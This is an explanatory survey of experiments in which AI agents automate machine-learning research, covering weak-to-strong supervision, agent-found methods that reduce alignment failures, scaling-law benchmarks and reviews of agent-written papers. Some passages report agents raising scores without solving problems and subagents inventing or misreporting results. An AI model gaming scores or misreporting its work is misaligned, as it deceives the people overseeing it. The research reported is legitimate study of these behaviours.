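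In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve three training programs. At least 13.1% of the agents' 1,197 attempts concerned the network's architecture. The agents lowered the loss of one language model by 0.8%, trained an image classifier 4.6% faster and raised a nanochat model's benchmark score by 38.7%.

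Most of that last gain came from an agent noticing that the attention code was slow and replacing it with a faster version. Later attempts used the time saved to train on far more text, and the score rose from 0.162 to 0.224. This took a correct diagnosis and some good engineering, but researchers already knew that more data helps. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original transformer.

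Other tests also suggest that agents find it harder to come up with new ideas than to improve existing ones. Prime Intellect had agents look for better optimisers for a small GPT model. When it required every idea to pass a novelty check, the agents could not produce any new ones. According to backlist's summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, agents on a similar task mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made. Two leading models also did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method.

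Agents can still beat published methods on a wide range of problems. Google's *ScientistTwo* (2026) did so on 86 of 107 problems, in areas including optimisation, reinforcement learning and language models. A second agent criticises the work at each stage, and the system checks its ideas on several datasets. The average relative gain was 25.2%, but this is hard to interpret because a relative gain depends on the measure. For example, raising accuracy from 98% to 99% is a gain of about 1%, or 50% if measured by the reduction in error.

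### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues gave agents a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model teaches a strong one. The weak teacher labels the training examples and makes some mistakes, and the strong student learns from those labels. Ideally, the student would learn the task without copying the mistakes. The score is the performance gap recovered:

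performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25 of the gap, so its score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

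The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. In the invented example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the compute for training.

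The agents proposed their own ideas and shared results and code. One method scored 0.75 by training the student on half of the examples. It chose them largely by how well the teacher's labels matched the student's internal representation, for instance by checking whether examples that the student represented similarly had the same label.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. They only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones, start from the researchers' code and check their score as often as they liked. An agent that checks often enough will sometimes keep a method that scored well only by luck, so results on other tasks are better evidence that a method works.

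The researchers tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on programming worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code. This weakness had not been apparent from the method's high score on the original task.

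The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear gain, but it shows little about whether the method that reached 0.97 would work in a production model. Anthropic's summary says that the researchers used the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues, the method used had scored 0.78.

A team of nine agents did much better when each agent's starting prompt gave it a different vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A second team without these directions quickly settled on a few similar ideas and scored lower, at a little under 0.7, which was still almost three times the human score. The comparison used only one team for each arrangement, so the true effect of the prompts could be larger or smaller. In earlier trials, agents given a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work. The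 agents that planned their own work often used little compute to test an idea's main assumption before starting a full training run.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues extended this approach to ten alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on training methods for a small model. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

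On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The best score for deception was 82%.

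The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Chen and colleagues' separate audit provides cleaner evidence, because they used the unseen benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models. In the audit, an AI tried to provoke each failure in conversations of up to five turns. The trained models, including the larger ones, behaved better in almost every case. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

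In both this experiment and the weak-to-strong one, agents sometimes raised the score without solving the problem, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For jailbreaks, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea.

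But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The result does show that agents with a good automatic score and experiments that need little compute can find better methods than an expert's untested proposal.

Human ideas didn't help the agents either. Agents that started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in another 30. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. This seems to conflict with the benefit of varied prompts in the weak-to-strong experiment. Human ideas may not have helped here because the newer agents began with a shared survey of published methods, which already gave them plenty of directions. They still stayed close to the literature.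 For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique.

This approach did better on a production-scale model than the weak-to-strong method had. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on its best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour in the audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent had an advantage because it optimised directly for this audit, which covered only the ten failures.

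Before each training run in the main experiment, the agent had to write a short paper about its method and the reasons for trying it. The system then locked the paper, so the agent couldn't change its reasons to fit the result. This is good scientific practice, but the benchmarks tested only whether the method worked, so a method that worked for a different reason from the one in the paper would score just as well.

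### Turning deep learning science into a score

Some questions in deep learning science could become scored tasks. For example, an agent might study records of past training runs and write a formula, which is then scored on how well it predicts the results of runs the agent hasn't seen. Tests of whether agents can discover scaling laws work this way. This table lists other possible scores.

| Question | Possible score | What it would miss |
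|---|---|---|
| How long will a network take to grok? | Error in the predicted delay | Why there is a delay |
| How will sharpness change during training? | Error in the predicted sharpness at each step | Why it climbs |
| Which learning rate will suit a wider network? | Extra loss from using the predicted rate | Why the rule works, and when it will stop working |
| Which parts of a network carry out a task? | Loss of accuracy after disabling everything else | What each part does |
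| What is a feature? | None until someone proposes a definition | Whether the definition is useful |

The first row shows how much the score depends on the choice of test runs. In the weight-decay experiment described earlier, the delay was roughly 12,100 steps at a weight decay of 0.1. The theory that delay is inversely proportional to weight decay therefore predicts 1,210 steps at 1.0. The actual delay was about 1,000, so the prediction was 21% too high. A smooth curve drawn through the measured delays would probably be more accurate, even with no theory behind it.

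At a weight decay of 2.0, the theory predicts about 605 steps, but most of the networks didn't generalise and the rest took far longer. If all the test runs had a weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, an agent could score very well without discovering that the theory fails just outside that range. Someone would also have to decide how to score a prediction for a network that never generalises.

More varied test runs would help, just as several benchmarks worked better than one for Chen and colleagues. The test could require the agent to predict what happens on new tasks, in larger networks and after interventions, such as removing most of the training examples halfway through a run. A curve fitted to ordinary runs would probably fail on these, while a correct account of the mechanism might succeed, so this test would reward explanation more than a simple test of prediction does.

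But whoever designs the test has to think of the interventions first. Varma and colleagues thought of retraining a grokked network on too few examples because of their theory of competing circuits. Before that theory, a test designer would have had little reason to include this experiment. A fixed score doesn't reward an explanation for suggesting a new kind of experiment, although this is one of the most valuable things an explanation can do.

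Pursuing a score can still produce some understanding. *Pro2 Agent* (2026) describes an agent that records what seems to be limiting performance, with the evidence for each suspected problem and its confidence in each, and revises the record as results come in. Running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent did about as well as Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on a test of improving language models after their initial training. Basing the record on evidence and updating it both contributed to its results, so diagnosis helps agents raise scores, at least in this system. However, these diagnoses concern one model and one task, and an agent working only for the score has no reason to find out whether they hold more widely.

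Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand their agents' methods, and that checking them takes much less time than inventing them would. But they expect this to change if training rewards only results, which would make science "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow. That would make the methods easier to study, although a clear description of a method does not by itself explain why it works.

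Scored tasks might also give deep learning science phenomena to explain. For example, a student model can recover almost the whole performance gap while learning from a much weaker teacher, which is surprising, and a theory of generalisation should predict when this will happen. The agents' logs would help because they include the failed attempts. A researcher could look for what the successful methods have in common and test whether that explains the result. This work wouldn't raise the score further, so someone would have to set it as a separate task.

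## Choosing which experiments to run

Scaling laws are also useful for testing how well agents choose experiments, because a program can score the laws on their predictions. Agents find good laws when someone else has already run the experiments, but they are much less reliable when they have to choose the experiments themselves.

### Laws from finished experiments

Lin and colleagues built the first such test, SLDBench, from eight sets of completed experiments. According to *SLDBench v2*, the paper on its successor (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agent received all the results at the start and had to write a law that predicted larger runs. The task specified the quantity to predict, and the agent chose which variables to include and how to combine them. Lin and colleagues' own agent, SLDAgent, started from a power law and revised both the formula and the program that fitted its constants.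 On the tasks they tested, it predicted the larger runs better than established laws that people had derived.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, list the ten top-ranked laws for six of the eight tasks, though they don't identify who or what wrote each one. One task concerns a language model that processes P altered copies of each input and combines the results. Here is one of its top ten laws:

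L(N, P) = L₀ + A N^(−α) / (1 + k ln P)

N is the number of weights, and L₀, A, α and k are constants to fit. According to this law, extra copies reduce only the part of the loss that comes from the model's finite size, and each one helps less than the one before.

### Two laws that agree on cheap runs

A law can fit every small run and still be badly wrong about large ones. Suppose the loss depends only on the amount of training data, D, and a researcher is considering two laws:

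Law A: loss = 1.5 + 2 D^(−0.3)

Law B: loss = 3.5 D^(−0.156)

| Training data, D | Law A | Law B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 3.14 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.71 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.56 |

Under law A, no amount of data can bring the loss below 1.5, but under law B, enough data would bring it close to zero. Yet if a new random seed typically changes the loss by 0.02, the researcher can't tell from the runs at 1, 2 and 4 which law is right. Repeating those runs would help little, because the researcher doesn't know the laws' constants either and could make either law fit by adjusting them slightly.

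Suppose that a run at D uses D units of compute, and that the researcher can only do runs up to D = 100 but wants to predict the loss at D = 1,000. The three smallest runs use 7 units in total and don't show which law is right. A run at D = 10 would give a useful hint. A run at D = 100 would settle which law is right, because the laws differ there by fifteen times the noise, but it would use 14 times as much compute as the three smallest runs together.

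### Agents that pay for their data

SLDBench v2 gives agents the same kind of problem. Meng and colleagues collected 127 sets of training records and kept 30 as tasks. Each task has at least 40 candidate runs, and the compute they use varies by a factor of at least 20 (about 9,500 in the median task). They kept only tasks on which a standard power law predicted the larger runs fairly badly, even with all the data. Most tasks involve language models, and others involve vision models and a protein model.

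In the passive setting, the agent gets the results of all the candidate runs. In the active setting, it gets a catalogue that lists only each run's settings and price, usually the compute the run took. It then works in rounds:

1. Buy a batch of runs and see their results.
2. Fit a law to everything bought so far.
3. Buy another batch, or stop and submit the law.

The hidden test runs are larger than the candidates, and the agent can't buy them. The agent has no spending limit, but it is told in its instructions that its spending will be reported alongside its accuracy.

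The score in both settings is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the test average)

For example, suppose three test runs have losses of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, and a law predicts 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared differences from the average add up to 0.08, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. A perfect law scores 1, and a law that does no better than always predicting the test average scores 0. Worse laws get negative scores, with no lower limit.

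Meng and colleagues tested eight agent systems. Each attempted every task three times in each setting, which makes 720 runs per setting.

| Model | Median R², all results given | Median R², agent chose | Median share of total cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35% |
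| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 18% |

In the passive setting, where the systems were given all the results, they did almost equally well. In the active setting, where they had to choose which experiments to run, their medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. A system's rank in the passive setting was a weak predictor of its rank in the active one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had the highest median in the passive setting and the second lowest in the active one.

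Much of the drop came from failed runs, meaning those that scored zero or less or produced no valid score. Their share rose from 11% of passive runs to 32% of active ones. Still, 46% of active runs scored above 0.5, compared with 72% of passive runs. Scores also varied so much between attempts that, depending on the system, 20% to 47% of tasks had a positive score on one attempt and a negative score on another. Small differences between systems in the table therefore mean little.

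### What the agents bought

There is good evidence that the agents did worse because of which runs they bought, rather than because buying data in batches is more awkward than receiving it all at once. Meng and colleagues compared each of 67 active runs in which the agent bought the whole catalogue with a passive run by the same system on the same task. The active run was better by more than 0.01 in 39% of pairs and worse by more than 0.01 in 30%, and the rest differed by no more than 0.01. These agents chose to buy everything, so they may not be typical.

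The agents tended to buy cheap experiments. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the candidates for about 3% of the total cost. Most agents sensibly began with cheap runs and moved on to more expensive ones, but they often stopped before covering the conditions that mattered. In one task, an agent had to predict a language model's loss at different batch sizes and learning rates. Hy4-Preview bought 51 results, 30 of them at a batch size of 2. It bought none at a batch size of 64 or 128 with a learning rate of 0.0001, although both combinations were in the catalogue and in the test. Its law for predicting the loss scored −83.3.

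Across the eight systems, those that spent less generally had a larger rise in failures. But Claude Opus 5.5 got the best median score with only 4% of the total cost, so an agent can do fairly well with a small budget. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both had a median spend of about 18%, but scored 0.555 and 0.235 respectively. This comparison is limited because DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending varied widely, from less than 1% of the total in 22% of its runs to more than 90% in another 28%.

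### Simple buying rules

Meng and colleagues also tried four rules that choose runs without looking at any results. The rules use the catalogue's groups, which are sets of runs that share a feature, such as network design. To compare the rules fairly, they fitted the same standard power law each time. The table gives the median R² at three budgets.

| Rule | 2% of total cost | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
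| Buy the cheapest runs first | −0.811 | 0.065 | 0.272 |
| Buy at random | −0.082 | 0.085 | 0.360 |
| Take turns between groups, buying the cheapest run left in each | −1.456 | −0.044 | 0.138 |
| Take turns between groups, spreading purchases from cheap to expensive | −0.005 | 0.027 | 0.323 |

Choosing the runs that use the least compute in every group was the worst rule at all three budgets, although it covers every group early. Choosing runs across a range of compute levels helped a great deal at the 2% budget because, as in the example with laws A and B, runs that use little compute are close together in scale, and a law's curve only becomes clear over a wide range. At larger budgets, choosing runs at random did slightly better still.

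When fitted to all the runs, the standard law reached 0.455, and the four strongest agents beat that at a median of 4% to 35% of the cost. But this comparison favours the agents, because Meng and colleagues had selected tasks on which the standard law did badly. A better test of how well the agents choose runs would be to give the same agents runs chosen by the best of these rules and see whether the agents' laws improved.

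If the form of the law is known, a program can choose runs very efficiently. Li and colleagues' method fits the law from 64 different starting points, because several sets of constants may fit the results almost equally well. It then compares the fits' predictions for the large runs and chooses the next run that should most reduce the differences between them, relative to the resources that run needs. Laws A and B both have the form E + A D^(−a), with E equal to 1.5 in one and 0 in the other, so the method could treat them as two candidate fits and look for a run that would distinguish them.

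On six of Li and colleagues' eight tasks, a scaling law fitted to selected runs using 10% of the total budget matched or beat one fitted to all the runs. The other two tasks needed 35%. Fitting to selected runs can be more accurate because the many small runs in the full set may pull the fit away from large-scale behavior.

An agent could use this method but would still have to supply the form of the law. Li and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable if the form is badly wrong, especially if behaviour changes abruptly at a scale the small runs don't reach. Abrupt changes are among the most important phenomena for the science of deep learning to explain.

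### A failed extrapolation

Meng and colleagues use a task called T22 to show how a reasonable-looking plan can fail. The agent has to predict how badly image models do at segmentation, which means labelling every part of a picture. The models fall into 22 groups, one for each combination of 11 network designs and two training methods, CLIP and MaMMUT. The catalogue has 173 runs, and the largest takes about 15,000 times as much compute as the smallest. The 58 test runs used between 640 million and 3.07 billion training samples, and no candidate run used more than 640 million.

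Larger runs cost more, so an agent on a budget can either buy a few small runs in every group or a full range of sizes in a few groups. DeepSeek V4 Pro mixed the two. It bought all eight runs in each of four cheap groups to learn the shape of the curve, two small runs in each of 14 other groups, and between three and six in each of the rest. That made 78 runs for 4.4% of the total cost. It then fitted this law:

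error = E + A D^(−0.05)

Each group had its own E and A, but the agent assumed that the exponent of 0.05 applied to every group. The law scored −10.8, and the 14 groups with only two runs accounted for 96% of the squared error.

Two runs weren't enough in those groups. The agent chose runs with 1.28 million and 3.07 million samples, while the largest test runs had 1,000 times as many as the larger of the two. The law can fit both chosen runs exactly with an exponent of either 0.05 or 0.3, so they can't determine which is right. An exponent of 0.05 implies that the error will fall 6.5 times as much over the thousandfold increase as it did between the two runs, while an exponent of 0.3 implies a fall only 2.9 times as large. Extrapolating also multiplies any noise in the small measured fall by 6.5 or 2.9, depending on the exponent.

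Meng and colleagues point out that a few larger runs in the neglected groups could have tested whether the exponent applied there. The agent had collected 78 results without checking the assumption that most of its predictions depended on.

### The cost of scaling-law data

An agent can test its judgement on SLDBench v2 without paying for training runs, because the program only looks up recorded results. But the original training for two of the benchmark's 14 sources alone took at least 1.09 × 10²³ operations in total. At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, that would take about 76,000 GPU-hours and cost about $150,000, roughly 9,000 times as much as the grokking sweep.

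Some scaling data is much cheaper. Meng and colleagues estimate that all the training behind the batch size and learning rate task took 1.55 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would cost about $2. But scaling laws for large language models need large runs. Li and colleagues mention one influential study that used more than 400 training runs, and they estimate that fitting and checking a law at industrial scale costs millions of dollars.

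### Comparisons with human experts

SLDBench v2 doesn't include human researchers, so it can't show whether people would have chosen better data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts on eight automatically scored machine-learning tasks. The model or the expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had a budget of 40 GPU-hours. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less compute to reach scores comparable to the best expert attempt on each task, by an estimated factor of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

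The two tests give agents very different feedback, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the poor choices in SLDBench v2. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the agent could check its score on data like the test data after each experiment, so it soon knew if an idea had failed. In SLDBench v2, no experiment the agent can choose directly shows how well a law predicts the larger test runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores.

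They also found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A researcher who made the same mistake in the earlier example might take a difference of 0.02 at D = 2 as evidence for one of the laws.

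These weaknesses may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' efficiency relative to experts has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

Older models did poorly when they had to divide a budget between small and large runs. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents worked on improving methods for training language models and could choose model sizes from 51 million to 345 million weights for their trial runs. Most did worse than when they had a fixed set of full-size runs, including Claude Opus 4.6, which spent heavily. Only GPT-5.4 did better, and it spent little.

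*AI Research Preference Models* describes language models that predict which of an agent's ideas will score best before the agent runs them. With these predictions, an agent took about 15 hours to reach the result it usually reached in 24. This helps when the goal is a better score, but it may not help choose runs for fitting a scaling law, where the most informative run may have an ordinary loss.

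### From prediction to explanation

In SLDBench v2, people have already decided what to predict, and the catalogue contains only experiments that somebody once thought worth running. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let agents propose new ones. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold that each result had to pass, and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Each model did this once alone and once as a team. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

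In 38% of cases, the agents' first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the agents often ranked their experiments in roughly the order they had written them, and Kanke found no evidence that their first choice was better than the experiment they wrote first. First choices also passed their thresholds more often than last choices (47% against 29%), so agents may partly favour tests they expect to succeed. AI models made all the judgements, and no human researchers did the same task for comparison.

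Several different laws can predict the same results well. In the task about processing several copies of an input, all ten of the top-ranked laws had an R² of about 1 on the test runs when Li and colleagues fitted them to all the data. But as the number of copies grows without limit, one of these laws predicts that the loss will fall to zero, and another predicts that it will level off above zero. At most one of the two can be right, and the test runs don't include enough copies to show which.

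*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) shows what an explanation could add. Its theory concerns how a language model's loss falls as training data increases, and it predicts the exponent from two measurable statistics of the language, γ and β:

exponent = γ / (2β)

The formula has no constants to fit to training runs, and it matches the measured exponents well, especially when the model can use more of the preceding text. This is progress on a problem that Simon and colleagues consider unsolved in realistic settings. A wrong prediction from the theory would also be more informative than one from a fitted curve. If someone trained models on a language with different statistics and the exponent didn't change as predicted, the explanation would fail. Agents in SLDBench v2 must submit a written explanation with their law, but only the law's predictions count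 towards the score.

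## Open research questions given to agents

In SLDBench v2 and the weak-to-strong experiment, people had already decided what the agents should predict or improve. In 2026, two groups gave agents less help. Kirgis and colleagues gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. The agents failed both tests, though they handled the engineering in the first very well.

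### Why conference review is a weak test

Developers have sometimes tested agents on open-ended research by submitting the agents' papers to conferences, as Sakana did with the AI Scientist's workshop paper. ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, although people helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence of research ability.

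One reason is that acceptance depends heavily on chance. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. That is a lot of disagreement because conferences reject most submissions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 25, only 12 or 13 papers are accepted by both. Each committee would then reject about half of the papers that the other accepts.

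Reviewers also don't have to check every detail, and many are inexperienced or work in a different area. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and mention only the ones that are accepted.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their alternative a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same question as a team of researchers without seeing their paper, and the researchers then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The team's answer isn't online or in the agent's training data, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

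Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. Their authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose budgets they thought would be enough. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with the $3,000 model budget described earlier. The agents had five days at first, and got a sixth day after both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rated as weak rejects. They could ask for reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools.

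The first question was about personas, which are stable patterns in how a language model behaves. Personas matter for safety because they can affect how a model acts in new situations, for example how readily it exploits a flaw in its training. The researchers asked whether personas can be treated as positions in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent's method was to train a model towards one trait, such as formality, and subtract:

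formality direction = weights after training − weights before training

Adding part of this difference to the original weights should make the model a little more formal. If the traits form a useful space, adding the directions for both formality and cheerfulness should make it both. The agent had to find out whether traits combine in this way, and whether they affect some behaviour it had not trained for.

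The second question was about prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables. A user supplies labelled rows, such as past patients and their outcomes, along with new rows, and the network predicts the outcomes for the new rows without further training. Its accuracy can fall when the new rows differ from the labelled ones, a problem known as distribution shift, and the network gives no warning when this happens. The agent had to design an alarm that works before anyone knows the true outcomes.

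Many changes in the data are harmless, so an alarm that went off at every change would be useless. For example, it should stay silent if a hospital starts treating more people from a group for whom the predictions are just as good. The alarm also had to rely on a feature specific to these networks, so that the same idea would be impossible or less effective with an ordinary model.

### Grades and findings

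The authors of the original papers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People had to solve only one technical problem, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of the study's coauthors had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

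The agents' reports were also largely accurate. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had misrepresented its results to make a paper more appealing. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five.

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The persona agent found that training models on only the style of such answers didn't cause this behaviour. The result interested the paper's reviewers, one of whom, David Africa of UK AISI, knew of no published work with this finding.

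The result is weaker than it sounds. The agent's own AI reviewer remarked that training on a harmless tone would, almost by definition, produce no harmful actions. Africa also noted that the agent never produced harmful behaviour at all, probably largely because its training sets were small. To show that style alone isn't enough to cause misalignment, the agent needed a comparison in which harmful content did cause it.

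The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the network, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed this paper, called the conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy, though in Nguyen's experience the signals the agent tried do fail. The agent recommended an alarm that uses only the network's predictions. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial shifts but only 0.60 on real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nguyen thought earlier papers had described this alarm.

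### Five recurring failures

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why agents that were good at the engineering wrote poor papers. They identified five failures.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours and evaluate three methods. It got some positive results from a quick test of the first method, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It then picked five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the results didn't hold up when it expanded the list to ten. It measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. But it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so a high count might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary.

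The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found most serious, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning weak experiments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

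If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better judgement in agents. This study can't show whether they can, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One of the outside tools did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

A third failure was that the agents didn't start over when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within the first 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours arguing that no such alarm could exist. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they required a paper and didn't let the agents give up, which may have encouraged this.

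Small early tests make such mistakes more likely. Suppose two of an agent's six ideas would work, and a quick test on a small artificial dataset detects a working idea 40% of the time. The agent would reject both working ideas 36% of the time (0.6²) and might conclude that nothing works. The agents in the study also began with their most ambitious ideas, so hasty rejections left them with the weakest ones.

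Both agents also managed their resources badly. They could check their spending and the time at any moment, but they left more than half of the model budget unspent. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

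Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions over time. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool.

The coauthors disagree about what caused these failures. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they committed to an idea too early and then couldn't abandon it. A fresh agent with no memory of the failed approach might help with the second problem but not the first. The agents could have started fresh subagents but rarely did.

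### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check that OpenClaw wasn't the cause, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the chosen one on a larger scale or writing the paper.

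The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the team's judgement, no new contribution. The agent did make one important improvement on the first attempt by finding and using a dataset in which the shift was real. It also preregistered its hypotheses and reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

Epoch AI's InnovationEval test gave agents a clear numerical target. They had to invent a language-model training method that beat a strong existing one, and the researchers compared the agents' gains with those of a human invention from January 2026.

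The invention improves on GRPO, a common method in which a model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass, the average mark is 0.25. Training then makes every token in the passing attempts more likely, with a strength of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every token in the failed attempts less likely, with a strength of 0.25. GRPO therefore penalises the correct parts of a failed program as much as the mistake. If all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing.

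Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, make use of the error messages as well. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the model the feedback on its attempt, such as a division by zero on line 73. It then recalculates how likely the model would be to write each token of the same attempt, now that it knows what went wrong. For each token,

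adjustment = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

If a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the adjustment is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that token much less likely. If the probability stays the same, the adjustment is zero. In one example, a model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was not to include n. The probabilities dropped around the mistake and hardly changed elsewhere. The model in effect acts as its own teacher, so SDPO doesn't need a stronger one. When the feedback only marks an attempt as right or wrong, SDPO shows the model one of its successful attempts instead.

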